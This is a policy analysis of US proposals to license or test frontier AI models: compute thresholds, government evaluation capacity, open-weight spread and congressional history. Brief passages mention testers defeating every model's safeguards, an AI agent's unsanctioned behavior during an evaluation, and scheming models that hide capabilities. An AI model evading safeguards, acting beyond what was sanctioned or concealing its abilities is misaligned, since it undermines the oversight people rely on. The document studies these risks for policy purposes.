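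A new regulator doesn't have to issue licenses. The senators' framework already included incident reporting, registration and audits, so they could have dropped the license requirement and kept most of what Guha and colleagues recommended. If companies would get licenses just by registering, as one reading of the text allows, the senators had already proposed something close to a system without licensing.

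## The points on which the two sides part

Much of the dispute over licensing depends on facts that neither side had in 2023. Supporters assumed that a law could define which models need a license, and that a public body could judge a model well enough to refuse it one. Critics expected licensing to burden the companies that complied while the danger spread among everyone else. By late 2026, there was some evidence to test all of these claims.

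### Which models need a license

The framework gave GPT-4 as an example but set no threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the same two senators introduced two years later, covers a system if training it took more than 10^26 operations, each a single calculation such as one multiplication.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the model that the senators used in 2023 to show who should register. That is about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold they chose in 2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on OpenAI's hardware and the length of the training run, and rates it as low-precision. But the true figure would have to be almost five times higher for GPT-4 to exceed the threshold.

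A few of Epoch AI's other estimates, from mid-2025, show how high the line was at the time:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the 10^26 line | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |
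| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |

Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were the only models with a compute estimate above 10^26. Epoch AI had no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold of 10^25, which the European Union uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks," would have covered GPT-4 and 32 others. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models exceeded that threshold. Their developers presumably could, so a regulator using a compute threshold would need to require developers to report their models' compute.

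The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should be much higher by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An exact count is hard to make from outside because many developers don't publish their training compute. The projections also count a base model and its later versions as one model, so a law that required a license for every version would cover more.

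One reason for the growth is that computing power is becoming more plentiful. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about four at the 10^26 threshold. Lee expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 47 at the threshold. The threshold, which only the most ambitious developers crossed in 2025, could soon cover fairly ordinary models.

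Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose new methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. A developer that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 next year and 5 × 10^25 the year after, when it could train an equally capable model while staying well below the threshold.

Post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after the main run, also weakens the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI relied more on post-training for GPT-5 and used less computing than it had for the older model. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, GPT-5 was below the senators' line, although it was OpenAI's leading model when they introduced their bill. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computing than GPT-4.5, so the drop may have been temporary. Its comparison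 also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5, and the bill doesn't make clear whether experiments count.

The Center for AI Policy pointed to "effective compute," a measure Anthropic used in its safety policy, as one possible fix. It adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method, so 5 × 10^25 operations count as 10^26 if the method is twice as efficient. But someone has to estimate the efficiency, and a company just over the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

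The federal government has since tried a threshold based on what a model can do, the kind Sam Altman said in May 2023 that he preferred. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up classified tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," and developers can voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

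Outsiders can't yet tell whether this threshold is a good one. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that the order doesn't specify what makes a model "covered." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized the testing framework in August but hadn't released it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who bet that officials were keeping the framework secret to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations.

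A compute threshold is easier to apply in advance than a capability test, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training but learns what the model can do only afterward. A law could use compute to decide who has to report and submit to testing, then use the test results to decide who needs permission to release. Mistakes in setting the threshold would then do less harm, but a dangerous model below it would still go untested.

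Researchers could measure how often that happens if they had the training compute and test results for the same large group of models, including some well below the line. If nearly all the models with dangerous abilities were above it, the line would be a reasonable filter. Developers have the compute figures and government testers have some of the results, so the main obstacle is lack of disclosure.

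### Whether a public body can judge a model

The best evidence that governments can test advanced models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November.

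With the developer's cooperation, a public body can find a dangerous ability before release and show a clear difference between two models, which was reasonable to doubt in 2023. AISI did need outside help, and built the network with a security firm, SpecterOps.

But the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. Constantin had reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that models were already becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks.

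AISI has also had trouble predicting the pace. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Capabilities would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Two later models exceeded even the faster rate. A licensing body that based its conditions on the November estimate would have had to rewrite them within months.

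Refusing a license also requires more than measuring a dangerous ability. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but certifying a model as safe means ruling out serious harm across millions of users, including harm from methods the testers never tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish that it was safe, because it may have lacked the ability or a more skillful tester might have got it to succeed.

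AISI had also switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with attacks, so the results describe the underlying model, not the product customers use. The test differed from real conditions in other ways, including having no active defenders and a setup error that gave the models extra starting access. The results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model's cyber capability, but OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards. A licensing body would have had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough, which the test did not measure.

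AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, and people could still override the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). If a license had required safeguards that testers couldn't defeat, AISI would have refused every model. A law that accepted breakable safeguards would need a standard for how much time, skill or money it should take to break them. The framework sets no such standard, and one would be harder to write than a rule requiring a company to have a testing program.

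Refusing a license could also do harm. A model that finds weaknesses in a network is useful to the people defending that network, which is why the executive order lets the government help choose trusted partners for early access. A licensing body would probably need options between approval and refusal, such as releasing a model to hospitals and power companies first.

The number of models could also become a problem. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government press release, describes AISI's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. AISI has tested about 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. Epoch AI's median projection rises from about 30 models above 10^26 in early 2027 to 235 in 2030, or almost 70 new models a year. The comparison is rough, because AISI does research rather than processing applications,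 and some licensing reviews would be quick. Still, a US licensing body would need to work several times faster than AISI has, or raise the threshold.

The United States has some capacity to test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In July, it worked with AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. One benchmark they used measures how often a model can develop a given software vulnerability into a complete attack. However, CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on agreements, and a company that expects a bad result may not want to sign one, a choice that a licensing requirement would remove.

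The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the executive order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It recommended using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. This seems to address Hawley's fear of industry capture better than conflict-of-interest rules alone, although the Federation acknowledged that another assessor would add time and cost.

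Testing can be dangerous. AISI has published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behavior during a routine cyber test. On October 1, 2026, it described security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work. A licensing body that handled every advanced model before release would need very good security.

Governments could find out whether they judge models well enough without passing a licensing law. Before each release, the testing body could record whether it would approve, restrict or refuse the model. A second team could test the same model without seeing that verdict. If the two teams often disagreed, a company that lost a license would have a legitimate complaint. If they mostly agreed, and the models they would have refused later caused more serious incidents than the others, supporters of licensing would have a much stronger case than they had in 2023.

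### Whether licenses contain the risk

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a wire story on a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees.

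A license that applies to developers would be hard to enforce against a foreign company such as Alibaba. Under the framework, Alibaba would have to register, but if it didn't, the oversight body would have no American license to revoke and no payment to block. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's select committee on China, pointed out that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A duty on deployers could reach Airbnb and DoorDash, but the framework's rules for deployers cover only disclosure and human review.

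The committees found that American companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading ones. Critics of licensing can fairly cite this as evidence that customers have alternatives. But no federal licensing law was in force when the companies chose, so the report can't show that licenses drive customers away. It also doesn't measure how many more customers would leave if American models took longer to release or cost more. The chairs were making a case for an American alternative, and their evidence about companies came from only three firms, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

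The report's evidence on danger is more troubling for supporters. In September 2026, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release only five months earlier. The committees noted that anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report also describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

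A U.S. refusal to license a model would probably only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, and that the gap was narrower on its later cyber tests. It cautioned that these results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in capability. A delay of a few months would help if software companies used the time to fix weaknesses, but it would help much less against a danger that can't be patched, such as assistance with making a pathogen.

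Licensing American developers might also slow foreign ones. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, whose outputs Chinese developers had collected through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Training on a stronger model's outputs lets a developer gain abilities without paying for all the computing behind them, which is another weakness of a compute threshold. A license could require American companies to check their customers more carefully, much as Brad Smith had proposed for data centers. The benefit would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on those outputs, and they have other sources of progress.

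Most evidence on the cost of a license comes from other industries. The cost of developing a drug is a poor guide, because testing a model doesn't take years of trials on patients. AISI's median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage. Building the test was the expensive part, but a public body can pay to build a test once and use it on many models, at least until it becomes too easy for them. A license would still require staff, records and security, and there is little direct data on those costs for AI.

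The drug industry's experience with delay probably applies better to AI. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* put an AI product cycle at less than 90 days, so a review as slow as the Food and Drug Administration's typical ten months would outlast three cycles. A patent protects a drug company's sales while it waits, but an AI developer's competitors abroad could catch up in that time.

Whether a license would keep startups out depends heavily on the compute threshold. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train." If that means $30 million, a run at 10^26 operations would cost about $83 million at the same cost per operation. A compliance bill of $5 million would add about 6 percent, which is unlikely to decide whether a company enters the market. The critics' argument is stronger against the framework as written, since it sets no threshold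 and would also cover cheap models for high-risk uses. A higher threshold would protect startups but leave out models like GPT-4.

The House chairs compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. This is decent evidence that warnings alone don't change what businesses buy. The comparison is less useful for estimating replacement costs, because removing a model doesn't require work on cell towers, though DoorDash estimated that removing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Models may also be harder to locate than towers, because a company may not know which model is inside a product it bought.

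The closest example from AI is the June 2026 export directive that led Anthropic to turn off two models worldwide. Chinese open-weight models remained available to download, so the whole burden fell on the company that complied. But the license required under that directive depended on each user's nationality, and a license to release a model in the United States wouldn't need to.

The House chairs didn't propose licensing. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The last two put duties on American businesses, which a US regulator can find. An open-weight initiative could conflict with a strict license, because a cautious regulator might refuse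 to approve a model that its developer can't recall after releasing the weights.

Better data on attacks would help most here. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, whether its developer was American, and whether the weights were open. License conditions could help prevent serious attacks if most came through services such as ChatGPT, but licensing American companies would do little more than delay them if most came from downloaded models with their safeguards removed. The South Korean case suggests the second possibility, but it is a single series of attacks.

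## Why the framework never became a bill

None of this evidence existed in the fall of 2023, when Blumenthal gave himself less than four months to turn the framework into legislation. He missed the deadline, and the 2023–24 Congress ended without a bill to create the oversight body or the license. Neither senator explained the reasons when they opened another AI hearing in September 2024, so any account of the causes involves some inference.

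The best-supported explanation is that the senators never made the choices a bill would have required. Weak support from colleagues and Majority Leader Schumer's separate process are the next best-supported explanations, but they better explain why a bill would have failed than why nobody introduced one. The evidence that committee jurisdiction or the AI companies stopped the senators is weaker. The change of government in January 2025 came too late to explain a failure in 2023.

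### What they introduced and what they didn't

At the September 12 hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped to "achieve legislation" by the end of the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He first said "we hope," then changed it to "I hope, at least," which may mean that Hawley hadn't agreed to the date. In an earlier interview with the news site CT Insider, which Inside Privacy cited, Blumenthal had hoped only to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready for Congress.

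*2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (2023), a press report from the week of the announcement, described a plan to introduce more than one bill based on the framework. The senators carried out a small part of this plan. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in elections, one of the harms the framework would have had Congress prohibit. He and Blumenthal had already introduced their Section 230 bill in June.

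Senator Josh Hawley's April 2024 press release about his work on AI, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024), also lists only those two AI bills. A press release can leave things out, but it would be strange to omit a comprehensive AI bill.

Blumenthal's own words five months later are better evidence. *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) records him saying that he and Hawley had "a draft framework" and wanted to hear how to strengthen it. He also referred to "our legislation," but then described the framework's list of principles. He cited other senators' bills on elections and deepfakes as examples of proposals that were "ready to become law," but did not say the same of the framework.

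Coverage of the two senators' 2025 bill also suggests that the framework never became a bill. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) said of their earlier work only that they had "backed a bipartisan legislative framework" in the previous Congress.

A senator needs a text to introduce a bill, but no votes and no permission from the leadership. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill with poor prospects, their Section 230 bill, which had powerful opponents and did not pass. Obstacles to passing a licensing bill therefore don't by themselves explain why they never introduced one.

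### The choices nobody had made

Brad Smith of Microsoft told the September 2023 hearing that the framework "doesn't attempt to answer every question by design." That was sensible for a document meant to attract comments, but a bill would have had to answer those questions.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of power. Under the first rule, GPT-4 would have needed a license in 2023 but not after enough more powerful models had appeared. Under the second, it would have continued to need one, as would a growing number of cheaper models. Smith called this one of the critical questions that people in industry, government and universities were still working on. William Dally of Nvidia said the answer depended on the application, and he wanted academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea to be able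 to release models "without huge barriers."

Leaving such questions open helped politically because people who wanted different laws could all support the same one-page framework. Smith, the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute all did, though they wanted somewhat different licensing systems. Any specific definition would have disappointed someone. Hawley and Blumenthal might also have disagreed with each other once they had to divide power between the regulator and the courts.

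Unclear definitions would explain why Blumenthal was still presenting the same principles a year after asking for comments, but this is an inference, and there is a decent argument against it. Unclear definitions are a normal problem in Congress, which employs lawyers to help members draft bills. In October 2023, the Center for AI Policy told the senators that the legislative text needed specific criteria, and it offered some. That same month, the Biden administration began using 10^26 training operations as a reporting threshold. The senators chose the same number for their 2025 bill, so they could have used it in 2023.

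Unfinished drafting therefore explains the missed deadline well. It is less convincing as the only reason there was still no bill in the following year, when the senators had time to pick a threshold and revise it later.

### Kennedy's "baby steps"

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the subcommittee, told the September 2023 hearing that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose." He said most senators knew only that AI could make life better if it didn't make it worse first. He expected Congress to take "baby steps."

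Senators John Kennedy and Brian Schatz had a bill that would require the owner of an AI system to tell consumers that its content came from AI and who owned the system. When Kennedy asked the three witnesses about both requirements, even this small step turned out to be complicated. Smith didn't think a person who used AI for the first draft of a speech should have to say so, any more than a senator has to point out which paragraph the staff wrote. On ownership, he noted that the Federalist Papers were published under a pseudonym. Dally would probably want to know who owned the system but wasn't sure the law should require disclosure. A licensing system would have raised many more problems than this rule did.

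Seven of the subcommittee's 11 members attended that day. Klobuchar praised the sponsors' leadership on the framework, but none of the five members besides Blumenthal and Hawley endorsed licenses. Mazie Hirono worried about unintended consequences, and Marsha Blackburn asked mostly about China. This is weak evidence about the other 93 senators, and Lindsey Graham had been enthusiastic about a licensing agency in May, but this was the friendliest audience the framework was likely to get in the Senate.

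Other senators who wanted binding oversight chose a narrower design. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models, limited to extreme risks such as AI-enabled biological or nuclear threats, according to Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

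Blumenthal knew he needed more support. In September 2023, he said the way to build a coalition was to inform his colleagues, and he promised more hearings. A year later, the subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, as announced in Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

The hearings don't seem to have produced a stronger demand for licenses. Two of the four witnesses in September 2024 praised the framework in their opening statements, but for parts other than licensing. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, mentioned the independent oversight body and the transparency rules. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, chose liability and the labeling of AI-generated content. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, listed six "building blocks" for AI policy, including outside audits and whistleblower protection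 but not licensing. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, asked mainly for research funding and disclosure.

Blumenthal pointed out that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which he had written with Blackburn, by 91 votes to 3, and he still thought the AI proposals could win similar support. But the House never voted on that bill before the Congress ended. A licensing bill would also have needed to pass the House, and it would have started with far less support.

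Lack of support is a good explanation for why a licensing law didn't pass. It explains why the senators never turned the framework into a bill only if they had decided to wait until they had a coalition. Blumenthal's remarks suggest they were waiting, but he never said so directly.

### Schumer's forums and roadmap

The day after the September 2023 hearing, Schumer held the first of nine private forums on AI. He ran them with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said more than 150 experts took part. The first forum included Smith, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

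Blumenthal said at his hearing that Schumer had been very supportive and that their efforts complemented each other. Hawley was less enthusiastic, thanking Smith for answering questions in front of the press and saying that was how it "ought to be done."

The forums made Blumenthal's timetable unrealistic, at least if he wanted the majority leader's help. The group held its last two on December 6, less than four weeks before his deadline. One covered guarding against AI risks, the subject closest to licensing. Those attending included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for strong rules in July, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and an analyst from ITIF, the think tank that had criticized licensing in May. They disagreed substantially about the danger of catastrophe but, according to the group's summary, mostly agreed that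 managing the risks would take more research and collaboration.

Schumer's group was looking for consensus, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can much more easily agree to fund research than to require companies to get a license.

The group published its roadmap for AI policy on May 15, 2024. The 31-page document does not mention licensing, a new regulator or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It cites several bills by number and calls for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. The "Section 230" it mentions is part of a defense law and concerns digital careers in the military.

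The roadmap covers many of the framework's topics, mostly as matters for committees to consider. For example, it encourages companies not to release systems that can't meet industry standards, and asks committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Eight months after Ossoff's questions, the majority leader's group had not decided which models the government should require companies to test, let alone license.

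*Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) said that the roadmap did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law. *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (Mintz, 2024), from another law firm, described such a law as still unlikely in that Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted licenses for the most advanced systems, worried that leaving the work to committees could delay legislation until it was too late.

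At a subcommittee hearing in April 2024, Hawley criticized the Senate's leaders for not bringing AI legislation to the floor. This is the closest either sponsor came to explaining why the framework never became a bill, but his complaint was about protecting elections and letting people sue over deepfakes. There was no licensing bill for Majority Leader Schumer to bring to a vote.

The roadmap also came four and a half months after Blumenthal's deadline, so it can't have caused him to miss it. There is no sign that Schumer asked him to wait. Schumer's process probably removed a reason to hurry, because by May 2024 the sponsors could see that the majority leader would not make licensing a priority.

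### A licensing plan in the right committee

Blumenthal and Hawley worked on the framework through a Judiciary subcommittee. Judiciary could handle some of it, such as new crimes and rights to sue, but the Senate usually sends export controls to the Banking Committee and much technology regulation to Commerce. The senators' Section 230 bill went to Commerce in 2023, as did their 2025 bill. They could hold hearings, but another committee would probably have decided what happened to the licensing proposal.

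Schumer's group said that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee." Five months before the group published its roadmap, Senator Ted Cruz had objected to the Section 230 bill partly because the Commerce Committee hadn't debated it.

IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024), a summary from a privacy professionals' association, relayed a *Politico* report in April 2024 about a bill planned by Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Young, a member of Schumer's group. The bill would require a license to deploy "advanced" models. Cantwell's committee had jurisdiction, so if jurisdiction had been the main obstacle to licensing, this plan should have done better than the framework.

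On April 18, the date of that summary, Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The bill contained no licensing system. Akin's *Sens. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn, and Hickenlooper Unveil AI Innovation Act* (2024) explained that it authorized the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to promote voluntary standards. The bill also set up places to test AI with the national laboratories. *Politico* may have been describing a separate bill that the senators later dropped, but Cantwell and Young do not seem to have introduced a licensing bill afterward.

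Even the voluntary approach didn't become law. The bill had broad industry support, and the Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Its supporters hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation, but it didn't make it into the annual defense bill. They were still trying in February 2026.

Jurisdiction would have been a difficulty for a licensing bill, but it explains little about why the framework never became one. It had not stopped Blumenthal and Hawley from introducing another bill that went to the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell's control of that committee did not produce a licensing law.

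### What the companies wanted

In September 2023, Microsoft gave the sponsors more public support for licensing than most members of their own subcommittee did. Blumenthal said he had found "a deep appetite, indeed a hunger" for rules in his conversations with industry leaders.

A year later, he sounded much less trusting. He complained that technology companies always told Congress they favored regulation, "just not that regulation," and then sent armies of lobbyists and lawyers. Toner said at the same hearing that AI companies often argued it was too early for any regulation because the science of AI safety was so new. She thought this was backwards, because if the science was that new, the companies didn't know how to make their products safe either.

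Business groups liked the alternatives to licensing. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, was pleased that many of the roadmap's more than 80 recommendations matched the Chamber's own, such as funding a national AI research resource. However, the Chamber's support for research funding does not show that it blocked licensing.

The timing also weakens this explanation. Altman's clearest retreat from licensing came in his Senate testimony of May 2025, 20 months after the framework was released. Companies may have opposed the framework in private much earlier. Federal lobbying reports wouldn't settle that, because a company has to disclose which issues it lobbied on but not which side it took. Emails between the companies and the sponsors' staff, or drafts of a bill with industry comments, would be far more useful.

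### January 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, which ended Blumenthal's chairmanship, and Donald Trump returned to the White House. By September, according to Axios, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

This probably made a new licensing agency harder to propose, but the two senators had already let a Congress end without introducing the framework as a bill. Throughout 2024, Blumenthal still chaired the subcommittee, a Democratic leader who had encouraged his work controlled the Senate floor, and the president was a Democrat whose administration had imposed reporting rules on AI developers.

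## What the two senators introduced instead

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. It comes closer to the framework's licensing regime than any other bill they have introduced together, but it would not require developers to obtain a license. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a federal testing program, and the Energy Department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. The senators addressed liability and child safety in separate bills, some of them with other partners.

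### Which models and companies the 2025 bill covers

The Senate bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, regardless of how people use it. The Energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. This stops the secretary from widening the law alone, but it also makes updating the threshold about as hard as passing a new bill, which is a drawback when training methods change every few months.

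A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. Taking steps to start a training run is enough to qualify, so a company's duties could begin before its model exists. The framework didn't settle how to treat a bank that adjusts someone else's model. Under the bill, the bank would count as a developer if the model was above the threshold and the changes were substantial, though the bill doesn't define "substantially."

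Deploying a system means releasing it, selling it or giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. The definition expressly includes open-source releases, which the framework's licensing paragraph did not mention. It does not cover a company's internal use of a model.

### What a developer would have to do

The process would run roughly like this:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department sets up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.
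2. Every covered developer has to participate in it.
3. On request, the developer hands over whatever the department needs to run the program. This may include the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training.
4. The department offers classified testing. Its testers have to try methods of defeating safeguards that are at least as strong as those it expects in the real world, and it brings in independent assessors where feasible.
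5. The developer gets a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers identified.

The tests are meant to show how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The bill lists several kinds, including loss of control, the risk of an enemy turning the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior," such as a model hiding what it can do. The list also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The labor item resembles the framework's plan to have the oversight body study employment, but it's hard to see how a laboratory test would measure a model's effect on wages.

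A developer that doesn't participate or withholds requested materials can't deploy its system. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum, so a company that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million. The fine applies to refusing to comply as well as to releasing a system unlawfully, so a company that used a large model only internally could still owe it.

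### Why this isn't safety approval

Suppose a developer joins the program and gives the department everything it requests. The testers report that the developer's model can plan an attack on a city's water system. The developer can still release the model the next morning. The department can recommend ways to contain the danger, but the bill gives it no power to impose them. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass and no procedure for approving or refusing one.

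The bill sets no safety criteria for deploying a model and creates no government clearance process. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* wrongly reported that a developer couldn't deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria," and that the fine was for operating "without government clearance." The items it presented as criteria, such as training data and model weights, are materials that the developer would have to supply.

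FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* came closer, describing systems as "sidelined" until the developer had shown that its product complied with the program. But the bill requires the developer to comply and sets no standard for the product itself. Axios and the advocacy group ARI summarized this point accurately, tying release to the developer's compliance.

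The bill requires developers to submit product information only when the department requests it, so a participating developer that received no request could release its model without submitting any. The sponsors overstated this duty in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, which says developers would have to submit the information before deploying new technology.

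The program could arguably still hold up releases. The department decides which materials it needs and when to request them, so it could send a new request the week before a launch, and the developer would be out of compliance until it answered. The bill also doesn't define "participate." If the word includes waiting for tests to finish, a slow test would delay a release. The department only has to "offer" testing, which suggests that a company could decline it, but then requiring participation would accomplish little. A court would probably have to settle what the word means.

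Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) took a similar view. It acknowledged that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty is regulation in effect and would certainly grow into something more active. The point about disclosure seems right, but the growth is less certain because the department couldn't turn its recommendations into permanent rules without another act of Congress.

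The bill explicitly bans release by companies that don't comply, a feature of licensing that the framework lacked. However, it doesn't provide for an official who approves or rejects applications.

### Licensing as a recommendation

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. Based on the test results, the plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any federal changes that might be needed, such as a new office, a new agency or more money. Read literally, the bill wouldn't allow the secretary to just report that licenses are a bad idea, though the secretary could recommend very light ones.

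The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Those options could include "potential nationalization," which goes much further than anything in the framework.

This order makes more sense than the one in the framework, which would have set up a licensing body before anyone had settled what it should test for. But the schedule is tight. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test models, analyze the results and write the plan, and the bill provides no new money for this work. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year, so a thin first version could be improved later.

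The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no expiry date, but it would presumably stop having any effect then, because developers could no longer take part in the program.

### How the bill compares with the framework

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Body | New independent oversight body | New program inside the Energy Department |
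| Trigger | Sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Permission | License that depends on four company programs; no stated ban on going without one | No license; no deployment unless the developer participates and supplies materials |
| Registration | Companies register and file information about their models | No register; the department requests what it needs |
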